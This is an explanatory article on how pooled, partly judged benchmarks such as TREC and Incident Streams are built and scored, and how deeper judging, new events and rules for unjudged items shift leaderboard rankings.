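# How pooled, partly judged test sets change leaderboard rankings between evaluation rounds

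## How a pooled test set is built and scored

A pooled test set is a partly labelled benchmark. Several systems process the same large collection, the organisers gather the items that those systems ranked highest, and people label only those. Researchers have tested search engines this way since the early 1990s. They now also use the method for classifiers, product search and the retrieval step of chatbots that look up documents before they answer.

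Pooling greatly reduces the amount of labelling needed, but it makes a system's score depend partly on which items were labelled. When the organisers later label more items or add new test cases, the same output from a system can get a different score and a different place on the leaderboard.

### Why nobody labels everything

TREC Incident Streams is a benchmark for systems that sort tweets sent during disasters. Its test data are divided into events, each a single crisis, such as a flood or a wildfire, with its own stream of tweets. The organisers typically collected millions of tweets per event, removed near-duplicates and released at most 50,000. *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff) reports that in 2021 the organisers released an average of 34,742 tweets per event, and assessors labelled an average of 2,555, or roughly 7 percent, per event they worked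 on.

The problem is worse for search benchmarks, because a document that answers one question may be useless for another. Assessors would have to judge every document again for every topic (a topic, or query, is the search counterpart of an event). Harman, in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, calculated that 742,611 documents and 100 topics would require over 74 million judgments, which was "clearly impossible". At thirty seconds a judgment, one full-time assessor would need about three centuries. Soboroff (2010), in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, puts the practical limit for complete judging at ten or twenty thousand documents.

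The first test collections were small enough to judge completely. The Cranfield collection of the 1960s had 1,400 documents, and its makers checked all of them against every question. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, traces pooling to a 1975 report by Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen, who proposed that assessors judge only the documents that a set of independent searches had found. A follow-up study in 1977 examined how the size of the pool affects comparisons between systems. The idea had limited effect until November 1992, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference. Harman and her colleagues realised that if they gave away the documents and topics, research groups would run their own systems on them and send in the results, providing the independent searches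 at no cost to the organisers.

### Pooling, step by step

In this example, the event is an earthquake with eight tweets, labelled A to H. Three systems try to find the tweets that emergency services should see. Each system submits a ranked list of its four best tweets, called a run.

| Rank | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | G |
| 2 | B | E | A |
| 3 | C | A | C |
| 4 | D | F | E |

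The organisers choose a pool depth of 2, so they take the top two tweets of each run and form the union:

$$\{A,B\}\cup\{B,E\}\cup\{G,A\}=\{A,B,E,G\}$$

The six places contain only four different tweets, because A and B each appear twice. An assessor grades each tweet 0 (not relevant), 1 (partly relevant) or 2 (fully relevant). Suppose the grades are A = 2, B = 0, E = 1 and G = 1. The organisers then score all three runs against these grades.

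Tweets C, D, F and H remain unjudged. H appears in no run, so leaving it unjudged has no visible effect. C is more of a problem because it ranks third in two of the three runs, one place below the cutoff. Unjudged items are usually counted as not relevant. Soboroff calls this the pooling assumption and adds, "Clearly it is not true". Evaluators hope it is close enough to true, and equally so for every run. When it is not, the resulting error in a run's score is called pool bias.

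The more the pooled runs overlap, the fewer documents there are to judge. In TREC-1's main search task, the top 100 documents from each of 33 runs could have produced a pool of 3,300 documents per topic, but Harman counted an average of 1,279 different documents. Organisers with a fixed budget can pool many runs to a shallow depth, so that every participant gets at least a minimal measurement, or pool fewer runs more deeply, which gives a better idea of how many relevant items exist.

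Classification needs an extra step before pooling because a classifier labels every tweet in the stream without ranking them. For Incident Streams, Buntain and colleagues rank each run's tweets by the system's reported confidence for each of 25 information types, such as requests for search and rescue or weather reports, and once more by predicted priority. They pool the top *k* tweets from each ranking, so with *k* = 10 a single run can contribute up to 260 tweets per event. Assessors work down the pooled list until their time runs out, so some pooled tweets can go unjudged.

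### From judgments to scores

Precision at *k* is the share of a run's top *k* items that are relevant:

$$P@k=\frac{\text{relevant items in the top }k}{k}$$

At *k* = 2 the toy runs score 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00. These scores involve no guessing, because pooling to depth 2 guarantees a judgment for the top two items in any contributing run (one whose top items went into the pool). At *k* = 4 the scores are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and they depend partly on the pooling assumption, which counts C, D and F as failures.

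Recall is the share of all relevant items that the run found:

$$R@k=\frac{\text{relevant items in the top }k}{\text{all relevant items for the event}}$$

Calculating true recall requires the number of relevant tweets in the whole collection, which nobody knows. The assessor found three (A, E and G), so organisers divide by three. Run 3 therefore has a recall of 1.00 in the toy case, but this would drop to 0.75 if D turned out to be relevant. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), a paper on searching a collection of 201,624 fashion images, states that its reported figure is recall of the pool and that recall over the whole collection remains unknown.

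F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For classifiers the formulas are the same, except that "the top *k*" becomes "the items to which the system gave this label".

None of these measures cares about order within the top *k*, or about the difference between a partly and a fully relevant item. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes account of both. Each item's grade $g_i$ counts for less the further down it stands, and the total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering of the known relevant items:

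$$DCG@k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad nDCG@k=\frac{DCG@k}{\text{best possible }DCG@k}$$

In the toy case, the best ordering has grades 2, 1, 1, which gives 2 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 3.13. Run 1 has the fully relevant tweet A in first place and no other relevant tweets in the top four, so its nDCG@4 is 2 / 3.13 = 0.64. (Some software uses $2^{g}-1$ in place of the grade $g$, which changes the numbers.) Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020) chose nDCG@10 as their main measure in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* because it uses their four-level judgments and focuses on the results users see first.

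| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P@2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| P@4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Recall@4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| F1 at 4 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| nDCG@4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Runs 1 and 2 swap places between F1 and nDCG, so a leaderboard order is always specific to a measure. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* that, for each query, recall and nDCG divide a run's own value by a value shared by all runs. The shared value comes from the judgments and can change when they do.

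A benchmark with *m* events needs one figure per run, and the standard choice is the macro-average, the plain mean of the per-event scores:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}s_e$$

Every event counts equally, however many relevant items it has. Giving each relevant item equal weight instead would let events with many relevant items dominate. Soboroff explains in *Overview of TREC 2021* that the field has historically weighted topics equally on the view that all users are equally important.

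Suppose the toy benchmark gets a second event, on which runs 1, 2 and 3 have F1 scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. Their macro-averages are then 0.59, 0.54 and 0.48. Run 3 was best and run 1 worst on the first event alone, but adding the second event reverses the order.

### How to compare two rankings

Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how far two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of runs and asks whether both rankings have them in the same order. With *n* runs and no ties there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, of which *C* are in the same order and *D* in the opposite order:

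$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the toy case, the F1 order on the first event is 3, 2, 1 and the nDCG order is 3, 1, 2. Two of the three pairs are in the same order in both rankings, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

If two rankings put a share *s* of pairs in the same order, tau is $2s-1$, so it can make the rankings seem to agree less than they do. Nelson and colleagues ranked 11 retrieval systems on a set of financial questions, once with human judgments and once with a language model's. The two rankings put 49 of the 55 pairs of systems (89 percent) in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.78.

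Spearman's rank correlation, written rho, works from how many places each run moves. If $d_i$ is the difference between run *i*'s two ranks, then, again without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Because rho squares each change in rank, one long move lowers it more than several short ones of the same total length. For the same two rankings of 11 systems, rho was 0.91 and tau was 0.78, so "a correlation of 0.9" is hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used.

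Tau and rho describe the field as a whole, but a participant mostly wants to know about one run. If new judgments move the winner among 20 runs down to sixth place, and the five runs below it each move up one, only 5 of the 190 pairs change order. Tau is then 0.947 and rho is 0.977, which most people would call near-perfect agreement, even though the winner has changed. Tau would be the same if the run in fifteenth place had dropped to last instead, because tau gives no extra weight to the top of the table.

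The larger the field, the more a single fall disappears into it. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, gives a real case from TREC-COVID, a 2020 benchmark for searching medical papers about the pandemic. She rescored the first-round runs with additional judgments. By precision at 5, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.945, and one run had moved 33 places. There were 143 runs and so 10,153 pairs, which means that a 33-place move by one run, with everything else in its old order, lowers tau by less than 0.01. This is why some evaluations also report the largest rank change of any single run:

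$$\max_i\,|r_i-r_i'|$$

where $r_i$ and $r_i'$ are the run's ranks before and after. It is a crude number that depends on one run and grows with the size of the field, but it catches what tau misses.

### Two ways a benchmark grows

Organisers can collect more judgments on the events they already have. They can increase the pool depth, or pool additional runs and judge whatever is new in them. In the toy example, increasing the depth to 3 adds only tweet C, because A is already in the pool. *MIPR*, a product-search benchmark from November 2026, reports that pooling the top 20 products from each of ten models raised the average number of judged products per query from 42.1 to 127.1. About five of the 85 new labels per query were positive. Deeper judging leaves the test questions unchanged, but scores change because the organisers know more about which answers were right.

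The other way is to add events, each with its own stream, pool and judgments. Scores on the old events then stay the same, and only the average changes, as it did when the second toy event reversed the ranking. Nothing about the first earthquake needed correcting. The ranking changed because the benchmark now covered a wider set of crises, and a system that does well on earthquakes may do poorly on other kinds of crisis.

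A ranking change after deeper judging suggests that the earlier order was based on incomplete labels. If the ranking changes after events are added, however, the earlier order may still have been accurate for the events it covered.

Benchmarks often deepen the judging and add new topics or events at the same time. TREC-COVID went from 30 topics and about 8,500 judgments in its first round to 50 topics and about 69,000 judgments in its fifth, by Voorhees's count, while the collection grew from about 47,000 articles to 191,000. Incident Streams also combined deeper judging with new events during 2021. You can't tell from two published leaderboards alone which change moved a run up or down. To find out, someone has to rescore the same runs on only the old topics or events, first with the old judgments and then with the new ones.

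## How unjudged items are scored, and which systems lose by it

Deeper judging takes time and money, so organisers have to publish scores before it is done and need a rule for items that nobody has labelled. Most evaluations count them as wrong. Researchers have proposed several other rules, which can give the same ranked list very different scores. The choice matters most for runs that did not contribute to the pool, because they usually have the most unjudged items.

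### One ranked list under six rules

Suppose assessors have judged 20 tweets from an event and found 4 relevant and 16 not relevant. A run returns these five tweets:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | relevant | unjudged | not relevant | unjudged | relevant |

If the two unjudged tweets count as wrong, precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40. The nDCG@5 is 0.54, because the run has a discounted gain of 1.39 and the best ordering of four relevant tweets would reach 2.56. Another common measure, average precision (AP), takes the precision at the rank of each relevant item that the run found, adds these values up and divides by *R*, the number of known relevant items:

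$$AP=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{item }k\text{ relevant}}P@k$$

Here AP is (1/1 + 2/5)/4 = 0.35. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all topics. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues write in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* that trec_eval, TREC's scoring program, counts unjudged items as wrong by default, but that this works well only when the judgments are close to complete.

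A simple alternative is to delete the unjudged items and close up the list, which researchers call a condensed list. The example becomes relevant, not relevant, relevant. Precision rises to 2/3, AP to (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42 and nDCG to 0.59. In a longer run, judged items from further down would move up to fill the empty places. Condensed lists tend to give scores that are too high, because the method is reasonable only if unjudged items are about as good as the judged ones around them, and they are usually worse. Fröbe and colleagues looked at documents that lost their judgments when one team's contribution to the pool was removed. On Robust04, a collection of news articles, 4 percent of those documents were relevant, against 20 percent of the pool as a whole.

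Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref, for "binary preference", which also ignores unjudged items. It depends on how many judged non-relevant items stand above each relevant one. TREC's guide to its measures, *Common Evaluation Measures*, gives the version that trec_eval computes:

$$bpref=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{n_r}{\min(R,N)}\right)$$

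The sum runs over the relevant items that the run retrieved, *N* is the number of judged non-relevant items, and $n_r$ is the number of those ranked above item *r*, counting at most the first *R*. In the example, the relevant tweet at rank 1 has no judged non-relevant tweets above it and the one at rank 5 has one, so bpref is (1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.44. Inserting any number of unjudged tweets into the list would not change this score.

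Buckley and Voorhees state that bpref is valid when, for a given system and rank, a relevant item is as likely to have been judged as a non-relevant one. They warn that a good system of a new kind could break this condition by retrieving items for reasons no pooled system shared.

A programming error also affected early bpref scores. Buckley (2005), in *bpref bug*, describes a run that retrieved five judged documents, the first not relevant and the other four relevant. The program gave the run 0.0 instead of 0.5. The correction barely changed most rankings, but in one task where systems returned only 20 documents per topic, average scores rose by half.

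Inferred average precision estimates what AP would have been with the whole pool judged. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, assume that the organisers form a deep pool and judge a random sample of it. To fit the example, suppose that all five tweets were in the pool and the sample happened to miss two. For each relevant item at rank *k*, the expected precision is

$$E[P@k]=\frac{1}{k}\left(1+p_k\cdot\frac{r_k}{r_k+n_k}\right)$$

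where $p_k$ is the number of pooled items above rank *k*, and $r_k$ and $n_k$ are the numbers of those judged relevant and not relevant. The 1 stands for the relevant item itself. The rest estimates how many of the pooled items above it are relevant, from the share among those that assessors judged. At rank 5 there are four pooled tweets above, and one of the two judged ones is relevant, so the expected precision is (1 + 4 × 1/2)/5 = 0.60. The estimate for the whole list is (1 + 0.60)/4 = 0.40. (Yilmaz and Aslam add a small constant to both counts to avoid dividing zero by zero when the sample contains nothing above rank *k*.)

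The method can underestimate a run submitted after the pool has closed. The run's new items could not have been sampled, and the formula treats anything outside the pool as not relevant. If the two unjudged tweets had been outside the pool, the estimate would have fallen to 0.35, the same as plain AP.

Another approach is to report a range. In *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, published in 2008, Moffat and Zobel modelled a user who reads the first item and then, after each item, goes on to the next with a fixed probability *p*. With $g_i$ equal to 1 for a relevant item and 0 otherwise, the score is

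$$RBP=(1-p)\sum_i g_i\,p^{\,i-1}$$

The weights of all possible ranks add up to 1, so the weight of everything unjudged gives the largest amount by which the score could rise. This amount is the residual. For a list cut off at rank *k* it is

$$\text{residual}=(1-p)\sum_{i\text{ unjudged}}p^{\,i-1}+p^{\,k}$$

where the last term covers the ranks below the cutoff. With *p* = 0.8 the example scores 0.28 and the residual is 0.59, so the true value lies between 0.28 and 0.87. With a less patient user, *p* = 0.5, the range is 0.53 to 0.88. Such wide ranges are honest, but they often can't tell two systems apart. Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, points out that evaluators then tend to drop the range when they average over queries.

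The residual is easy to calculate because rank-biased precision never compares a run with the best possible list. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, distinguish such measures from AP and nDCG, whose divisor can change when an unjudged item turns out to be relevant. In a small example from Fröbe and colleagues, a run returns an item of grade 1 followed by an unjudged item, and the pool contains no other relevant items. If the unjudged item is treated as irrelevant, nDCG@2 is 1.00. If it turns out to have grade 2, the ideal order puts it first and the run's true score is 0.80, so the supposed lower bound of 1.00 was too high. Bounds that are guaranteed to hold run from 0.09 to 1.00 in this case, a range too wide to be useful.

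Their own method, published in 2023, repeatedly fills the gaps with made-up judgments. For each unjudged item, the program draws a grade at random. The probability of each grade is the average of its frequency in the pool and its frequency among the run's own judged items. The program then removes an item with the drawn grade from the judged items that the run did not retrieve, and gives that grade to the unjudged item. If no item with that grade remains, it uses one with the highest lower grade available. This swap keeps the divisor of nDCG the same for every run. Without it, a run with invented relevant items could score above 1, or its score would no longer be comparable with the others. The estimate is the most frequent score over 1,000 repetitions.

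In the example, 20 percent of the pool and 67 percent of the run's judged tweets are relevant, so each unjudged tweet is drawn as relevant with probability 0.43. There are only four possible results:

| Tweets drawn as relevant | Probability | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Rank 4 only | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Rank 2 only | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.96 |

The most likely single score is 0.54, although the chance of a higher score is two in three. Cutting the distribution at its 75th percentile lowers the upper bound from 0.96 to 0.79. The weak point is that the rates come from judged items, and the unjudged ones may be quite different.

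| Rule | Score of the example list |
|---|---|
| Count as wrong | P@5 0.40, AP 0.35, nDCG@5 0.54 |
| Condensed list | P 0.67, AP 0.42, nDCG 0.59 |
| bpref | 0.44 |
| Inferred AP | 0.40 |
| Rank-biased precision, *p* = 0.8 | 0.28 to 0.87 |
| Bootstrapped nDCG@5 | 0.54 most likely, 0.79 at the 75th percentile |

### Why later runs lose

If both unjudged tweets in the example are relevant, the run's true precision at 5 is 0.80. Had its team contributed it to a pool of depth 5, assessors would have judged both tweets and the run would have scored 0.80. Because the team submitted it later, it scores 0.40 and ranks below a contributing run that has three relevant tweets out of five and scores 0.60.

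In its simplest form, pool bias means that a later run gets credit only for relevant items that some earlier system also ranked highly. A later run loses little if it resembles the contributing runs, but can lose a lot if it finds different relevant items. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues call evaluation by pooling "inherently biased" against systems that did not contribute.

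Voorhees calls a test collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, and reusable if it also has no bias against systems that did not. Pooling to a fixed depth makes a collection fair at that depth if the assessors judge everything in the pool.

Systems that contributed to the pool can also lose when assessors judge only part of it. Voorhees built two small judgment sets of equal size, averaging 300 judgments per topic, from a news search collection that TREC made in 2017. For one set, she sampled documents at random within bands of ranks. For the other, she used a "bandit" method, which keeps choosing documents from whichever run has the best record of relevant ones so far. She then compared each set's ranking of the runs with the ranking from the full judgments.

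| Selection method | Tau, precision at 10 | Largest drop in rank | Tau, MAP | Largest drop in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random within bands | 0.999 | 1 | 0.961 | 7 |
| Bandit | 0.937 | 11 | 0.980 | 2 |

The bandit method went wrong on one topic that had 324 known relevant documents, more than the budget could cover. One run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, so the method kept picking documents from that run, which supplied a third of the relevant documents in the set. Voorhees concludes that organisers should aim for an unbiased set of relevant items, even if it is smaller.

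### Classifiers have a different problem

A search system returns a short list that may include unjudged items, whereas a classifier labels every tweet in the stream, including all the judged ones. Organisers can therefore score early and late classifiers on the same judged tweets, without penalising the late ones for unjudged tweets.

The judged tweets are still an odd sample, however. In Incident Streams, they come from the tweets about which the contributing systems were most confident. Take an invented stream of 10,000 tweets, of which 100 are urgent. Assessors have judged 500, including 60 of the urgent ones. A new classifier marks 150 tweets as urgent:

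| | Among the judged tweets | Elsewhere in the stream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked urgent | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Falsely marked urgent | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Over the whole stream, the new system's precision is 90/150 = 0.60 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.90. On the judged tweets alone, both are 50/60 = 0.83. Counting unjudged tweets as wrong would have cut its precision to 50/150 = 0.33. Scoring only the judged tweets removes that penalty but makes precision far too high, because most of the new system's false alarms are unjudged. The contributors' most confident false alarms, however, are all in the pool, because the pool was built from the tweets they were most confident about.

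The 40 urgent tweets that the classifier found outside the pool don't count either. They may be its main advantage over the older systems, but its score would be the same if it had missed them all. Scoring only the judged items therefore replaces a clear penalty on new systems with an error that can raise or lower their scores. The size of the error depends on how the new system handles tweets that no contributor was confident about.

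### Measuring the bias by leaving a team out

Zobel's 1998 paper *How reliable are the results of large-scale information retrieval experiments?* introduced a way to estimate pool bias by treating each contributing run as if it had arrived too late for the pool. The tester removes from the judgments every relevant document that only that run contributed, rescores the run and records the change in its score. The tester then averages the changes across all contributing runs.

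A team's runs are often near-copies of one another, so deleting what one run alone contributed may delete almost nothing. Later testers therefore used a stricter version and removed everything that only one team had found. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, bring together results for a number of TREC collections:

| Collection | Average change in score |
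|---|---|
| TREC-3 news search (one run left out) | 2.2% |
| TREC-5 news search (one run left out) | 0.5% |
| TREC-8 news search | 0.8% |
| TREC-9 web search | 1.1% |
| TREC-8 cross-language search | 6.3% |
| TREC 2001 cross-language search | 8.0% |

Changing the assessors or the choice of topics can also move scores by one or two percent, so TREC's organisers treated differences that small as noise and considered those collections reusable. The cross-language collections had too few participants in some languages. Buckley and colleagues advise caution when a new run has many unjudged documents near the top.

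Zobel found that comparisons between systems appeared reliable even though the pools had missed many relevant documents, which made recall look better than it was. According to a TREC summary, the comparisons could still be reliable because the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics. If every system loses about the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

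A small change in scores when a team is left out doesn't prove that a collection is fair to new systems, though. If all the contributing systems work in much the same way, hardly any document is unique to one team, so leaving out a team changes almost nothing. The test can show that one of these systems would have scored nearly as well without contributing to the pool, but not what would happen to a kind of system that was never in the pool.

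The test doesn't work for collections built in some newer ways. For TREC's deep learning tracks in 2019 and 2020, assessors began with shallow pools, and software trained on their judgments then suggested more documents to read, in 2020 and for part of the process in 2019. Voorhees notes that it no longer makes sense to ask which team alone found a document, since the software might have found it anyway. When simulations removed a team from the entire process and let the software search again, the system rankings agreed closely, and only one of 5,760 comparisons had a tau below 0.92, but she still called the collections only "probably" reusable.

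### When one kind of document fills the pool

The clearest sign of pool bias in the older TREC collections came from a run with unremarkable scores. The 2005 pools for AQUAINT, a collection of just over a million news articles, drew on 50 runs. The organisers took the top 55 documents from each run for each of 50 topics. They expected a good pool because the runs were unusually varied and some involved human searchers.

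Earlier TRECs had used the same 50 topics with a different set of documents, and one run, from Chris Buckley's company Sabir Research, built its queries from those documents rather than from the wording of the topics. For each topic, Buckley's system took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the old relevant documents, adjusted their weights until they separated those documents from the rest, and searched AQUAINT with the weighted terms.

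Sabir's run finished just above the median, with a MAP of 0.266. But about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant and had been contributed by no other run, a higher proportion than for any run in the history of TREC's main search collections. If Sabir had not taken part, the run's MAP would have been 0.202, or 23 percent lower. The next largest drop was 12 percent and all the others were 8 percent or less, so the average over all runs looked harmless at 3.2 percent.

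To find out what was special about these documents, Buckley and colleagues measured how often they contained the words of the topic's title, the few words that most systems use as a query. For a set of documents *C* and a title with *t* words, they calculated

$$\text{titlestat}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{w}\frac{|C_w|}{\min(|C|,\,df_w)}$$

where $|C_w|$ is the number of documents in the set that contain the word *w*, and $df_w$ is the number in the whole collection that do. A value of 1 means that every document contains every title word, as far as the word's rarity allows. They then averaged the values over topics.

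For the same 50 topics, the known relevant documents scored 0.588 in the earlier collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT, with AQUAINT higher on 48 topics. The documents that Sabir's run retrieved averaged 0.388, against 0.600 for the other runs. The relevant documents that only Sabir contributed scored 0.530. This shows that there were relevant documents with fewer title words that 49 other runs had not contributed to the pool.

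The cause is the size of the collection relative to the pool. Most systems rank documents containing the title words first. In a small collection they soon run out of these, so the pool also includes other kinds of documents. A larger collection has many more documents with the title words, which can fill the top 55 places by themselves. Buckley and colleagues found no relation between the size of the effect and a topic's number of relevant documents, so choosing topics with few relevant documents would not have solved the problem.

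They expected the bias to be worse in TREC's Terabyte collections of 2004 and 2005, which had 25 million web pages. Documents at rank 100 still had a titlestat of about 0.8, and those at rank 1,000 had about 0.68, so even many more judgments would still have mostly covered documents containing the title words. Yet the leave-out test on the 2005 collection showed an average change of only 3.9 percent, with a maximum of 17.7 percent. The test could not reveal the bias because nearly all the runs had searched with the title words and so shared it.

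The researchers call the evidence for the Terabyte collections circumstantial, because no run like Sabir's exposed missing documents there. A high titlestat also does not prove bias on its own. A much smaller web collection from TREC-8 had a value of 0.850, but when the researchers built a Sabir-style run for it and judged the run's top 15 unjudged documents for each topic, they found less than one new relevant document per topic on average. The evidence for AQUAINT is much stronger, because they could compare the same topics across two news collections and had a run that had found the missing kind of document.

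### Old pools and neural systems

Buckley and colleagues warned that a system that matched concepts instead of words might retrieve many relevant but unjudged documents. Neural search systems do roughly this. They represent text as numbers learned from large amounts of data, so a document can match a query without sharing its words. Most TREC collections date from before such systems were common, and their pools came from traditional systems, which mainly match and weight words.

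Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated using a pool built from traditional runs to evaluate neural runs. They used the TREC 2019 deep learning track, which had 43 judged queries and two tasks, finding documents and finding short passages. Neural models were used in 27 of the 38 document runs and 26 of the 37 passage runs.

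The researchers split the traditional runs at random into two halves, keeping all runs from one team together. They built a pool from the top ten results of one half and scored the remaining traditional runs and all the neural runs with only those judgments. Then they compared the resulting order with the order from the full pool. They repeated this with ten random splits and did the same with pools built from half the neural runs. The average values of tau by nDCG@10 were:

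| Task and pool | Traditional runs | Neural runs | All test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, traditional pool | 0.772 | 0.681 | 0.676 |
| Documents, neural pool | 0.774 | 0.836 | 0.852 |
| Passages, traditional pool | 0.789 | 0.574 | 0.612 |
| Passages, neural pool | 0.890 | 0.874 | 0.881 |

A tau of 0.574 means that about one in five pairs of neural runs was ranked in the wrong order. The study's other main measure, mean reciprocal rank, did far worse. It averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant item, so a single missing judgment at the top can greatly change a query's score. With traditional pools, its tau for neural runs was −0.120 for documents and 0.004 for passages, which is no better than chance.

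Neural runs also tended to score too low on the traditional pools, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that a neural system was worse than a traditional one. Comparisons among neural systems were less reliable too, because their order depended partly on how many of their relevant documents the traditional systems had found.

The neural pools had more contributing runs, about 13 (half of 26 or 27) compared with five or six (half of 11) for the traditional pools. That may be why they were better even for ordering traditional runs that had not contributed. But pool size can't easily explain why the same traditional pool ordered neural runs less reliably than traditional ones, in both tasks and by both measures. The study covers one year's runs and pools of depth 10. In the document task, the traditional runs found more relevant documents than the neural ones once the pool went deep enough,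 so a deep traditional pool might do less harm. In the passage task, the neural runs stayed ahead at every depth.

The neural runs in this study date from 2019, and search models have changed a great deal since then. The tau values should not be applied to current retrievers, which may differ from the systems that contributed to the pools more or less than the 2019 runs did. Incomplete pools remain a problem with current models. Deeper judging for *MIPR* found positives that the shallower pools had missed, but the number of missed positives alone does not show which systems had scored lower because of them.

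### What a scoring rule can repair

The rules work well when the missing judgments are missing at random. Yilmaz and Aslam took the full judgments from TREC-8, kept random samples of them and compared each measure with the true MAP of the runs:

| Share of judgments kept | Typical error, inferred AP | Typical error, bpref | Tau, inferred AP | Tau, bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.920 | 0.899 |
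| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.843 | 0.807 |

The typical error here is the root mean square difference. Even with one judgment in twenty, inferred AP was close to the true values. The bpref scores moved away from MAP, as one might expect of a different measure, but ranked the runs nearly as well as inferred AP did. Buckley and Voorhees had earlier found that the bpref ranking kept a tau above 0.9 with the bpref ranking from the full judgments until only a quarter of the TREC-8 judgments remained, or half in a noisier web collection.

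All these experiments removed judgments without regard to who had found the document, so they did not measure pool bias. In a real pool, unjudged documents are concentrated in runs that differ from those that contributed to the pool. Fröbe and colleagues tested the rules under these conditions by leaving out one team at a time from three collections. On average, bootstrapped nDCG recovered the order of the runs best, with a tau of 0.832, against 0.801 for counting unjudged items as wrong and 0.773 for condensed lists. But on ClueWeb09, a collection of a billion web pages, counting unjudged items as wrong gave 0.821 and bootstrapping gave 0.716.

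Fröbe and colleagues also used a real case. Thakur and colleagues had run three neural systems, ANCE, ColBERT and TAS-B, on TREC-COVID after the evaluation was over, and then obtained judgments for the unjudged documents in each system's top ten. Fröbe and colleagues could therefore compare each rule's nDCG@10 with the score after judging. They included the best run from TREC-COVID's first round, which had no unjudged documents.

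| System | Unjudged in top 10 | Count as wrong | Condensed list | Bootstrapped | After judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |
| Best first-round run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant put ANCE below the best first-round run and ColBERT level with it, when both were in fact well ahead. Condensed lists corrected that error but put TAS-B ahead of the first-round run, although TAS-B was far behind. Bootstrapping got all three comparisons right, but its score for TAS-B was still 0.078 too high. On the topics where between a quarter and half of TAS-B's top ten was unjudged, the bootstrapped score was 0.250 too high, while counting unjudged documents as irrelevant happened to give exactly the right score.

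For a single comparison, knowing the direction of the error can be more useful than having a better estimate. Buckley and colleagues point out that counting unjudged documents as wrong can only hurt the run that has them. If a new system beats the published TREC results under that rule, the win stands, because complete judgments could only have helped it. If it loses, the comparison is undecided. With nDCG, the changing divisor can produce exceptions, but Fröbe and colleagues found them to be rare and small. This reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between two new systems, since either one may have lost more than the other.

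No rule can determine how the assessors would have judged a particular document. Suppose two late runs both produce the list from the start of this section (relevant, unjudged, not relevant, unjudged, relevant), with the same judged tweets. The unjudged tweets in one run are calls for rescue that every earlier system missed, and in the other they are spam. All six rules give the two runs identical scores, so someone has to read the four unjudged tweets to tell the runs apart.

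## What more judgments on the same events do to scores and ranks

When assessors judge the remaining items, the runs that returned those items get their proper scores. Other runs' scores can change too, even though their output hasn't changed. More judgments affect scores in three ways, but some measures are affected in only one.

### Three effects of deeper judging

In the earthquake example, the organisers pooled the top two tweets of each run, and the assessor found three relevant tweets: A, E and G. Suppose they now extend the pool to depth 4, which adds C, D and F. The assessor grades D as partly relevant and the other two as not relevant. The scores change as follows:

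| | P@4 | Recall@4 | nDCG@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.25 → 0.50 | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Run 2 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.46 |
| Run 3 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 1.00 → 0.75 | 0.86 → 0.76 |

Run 1 gains because it returned D, which used to count as a mistake. If unjudged items count as wrong, new judgments can raise precision at *k* but never lower it.

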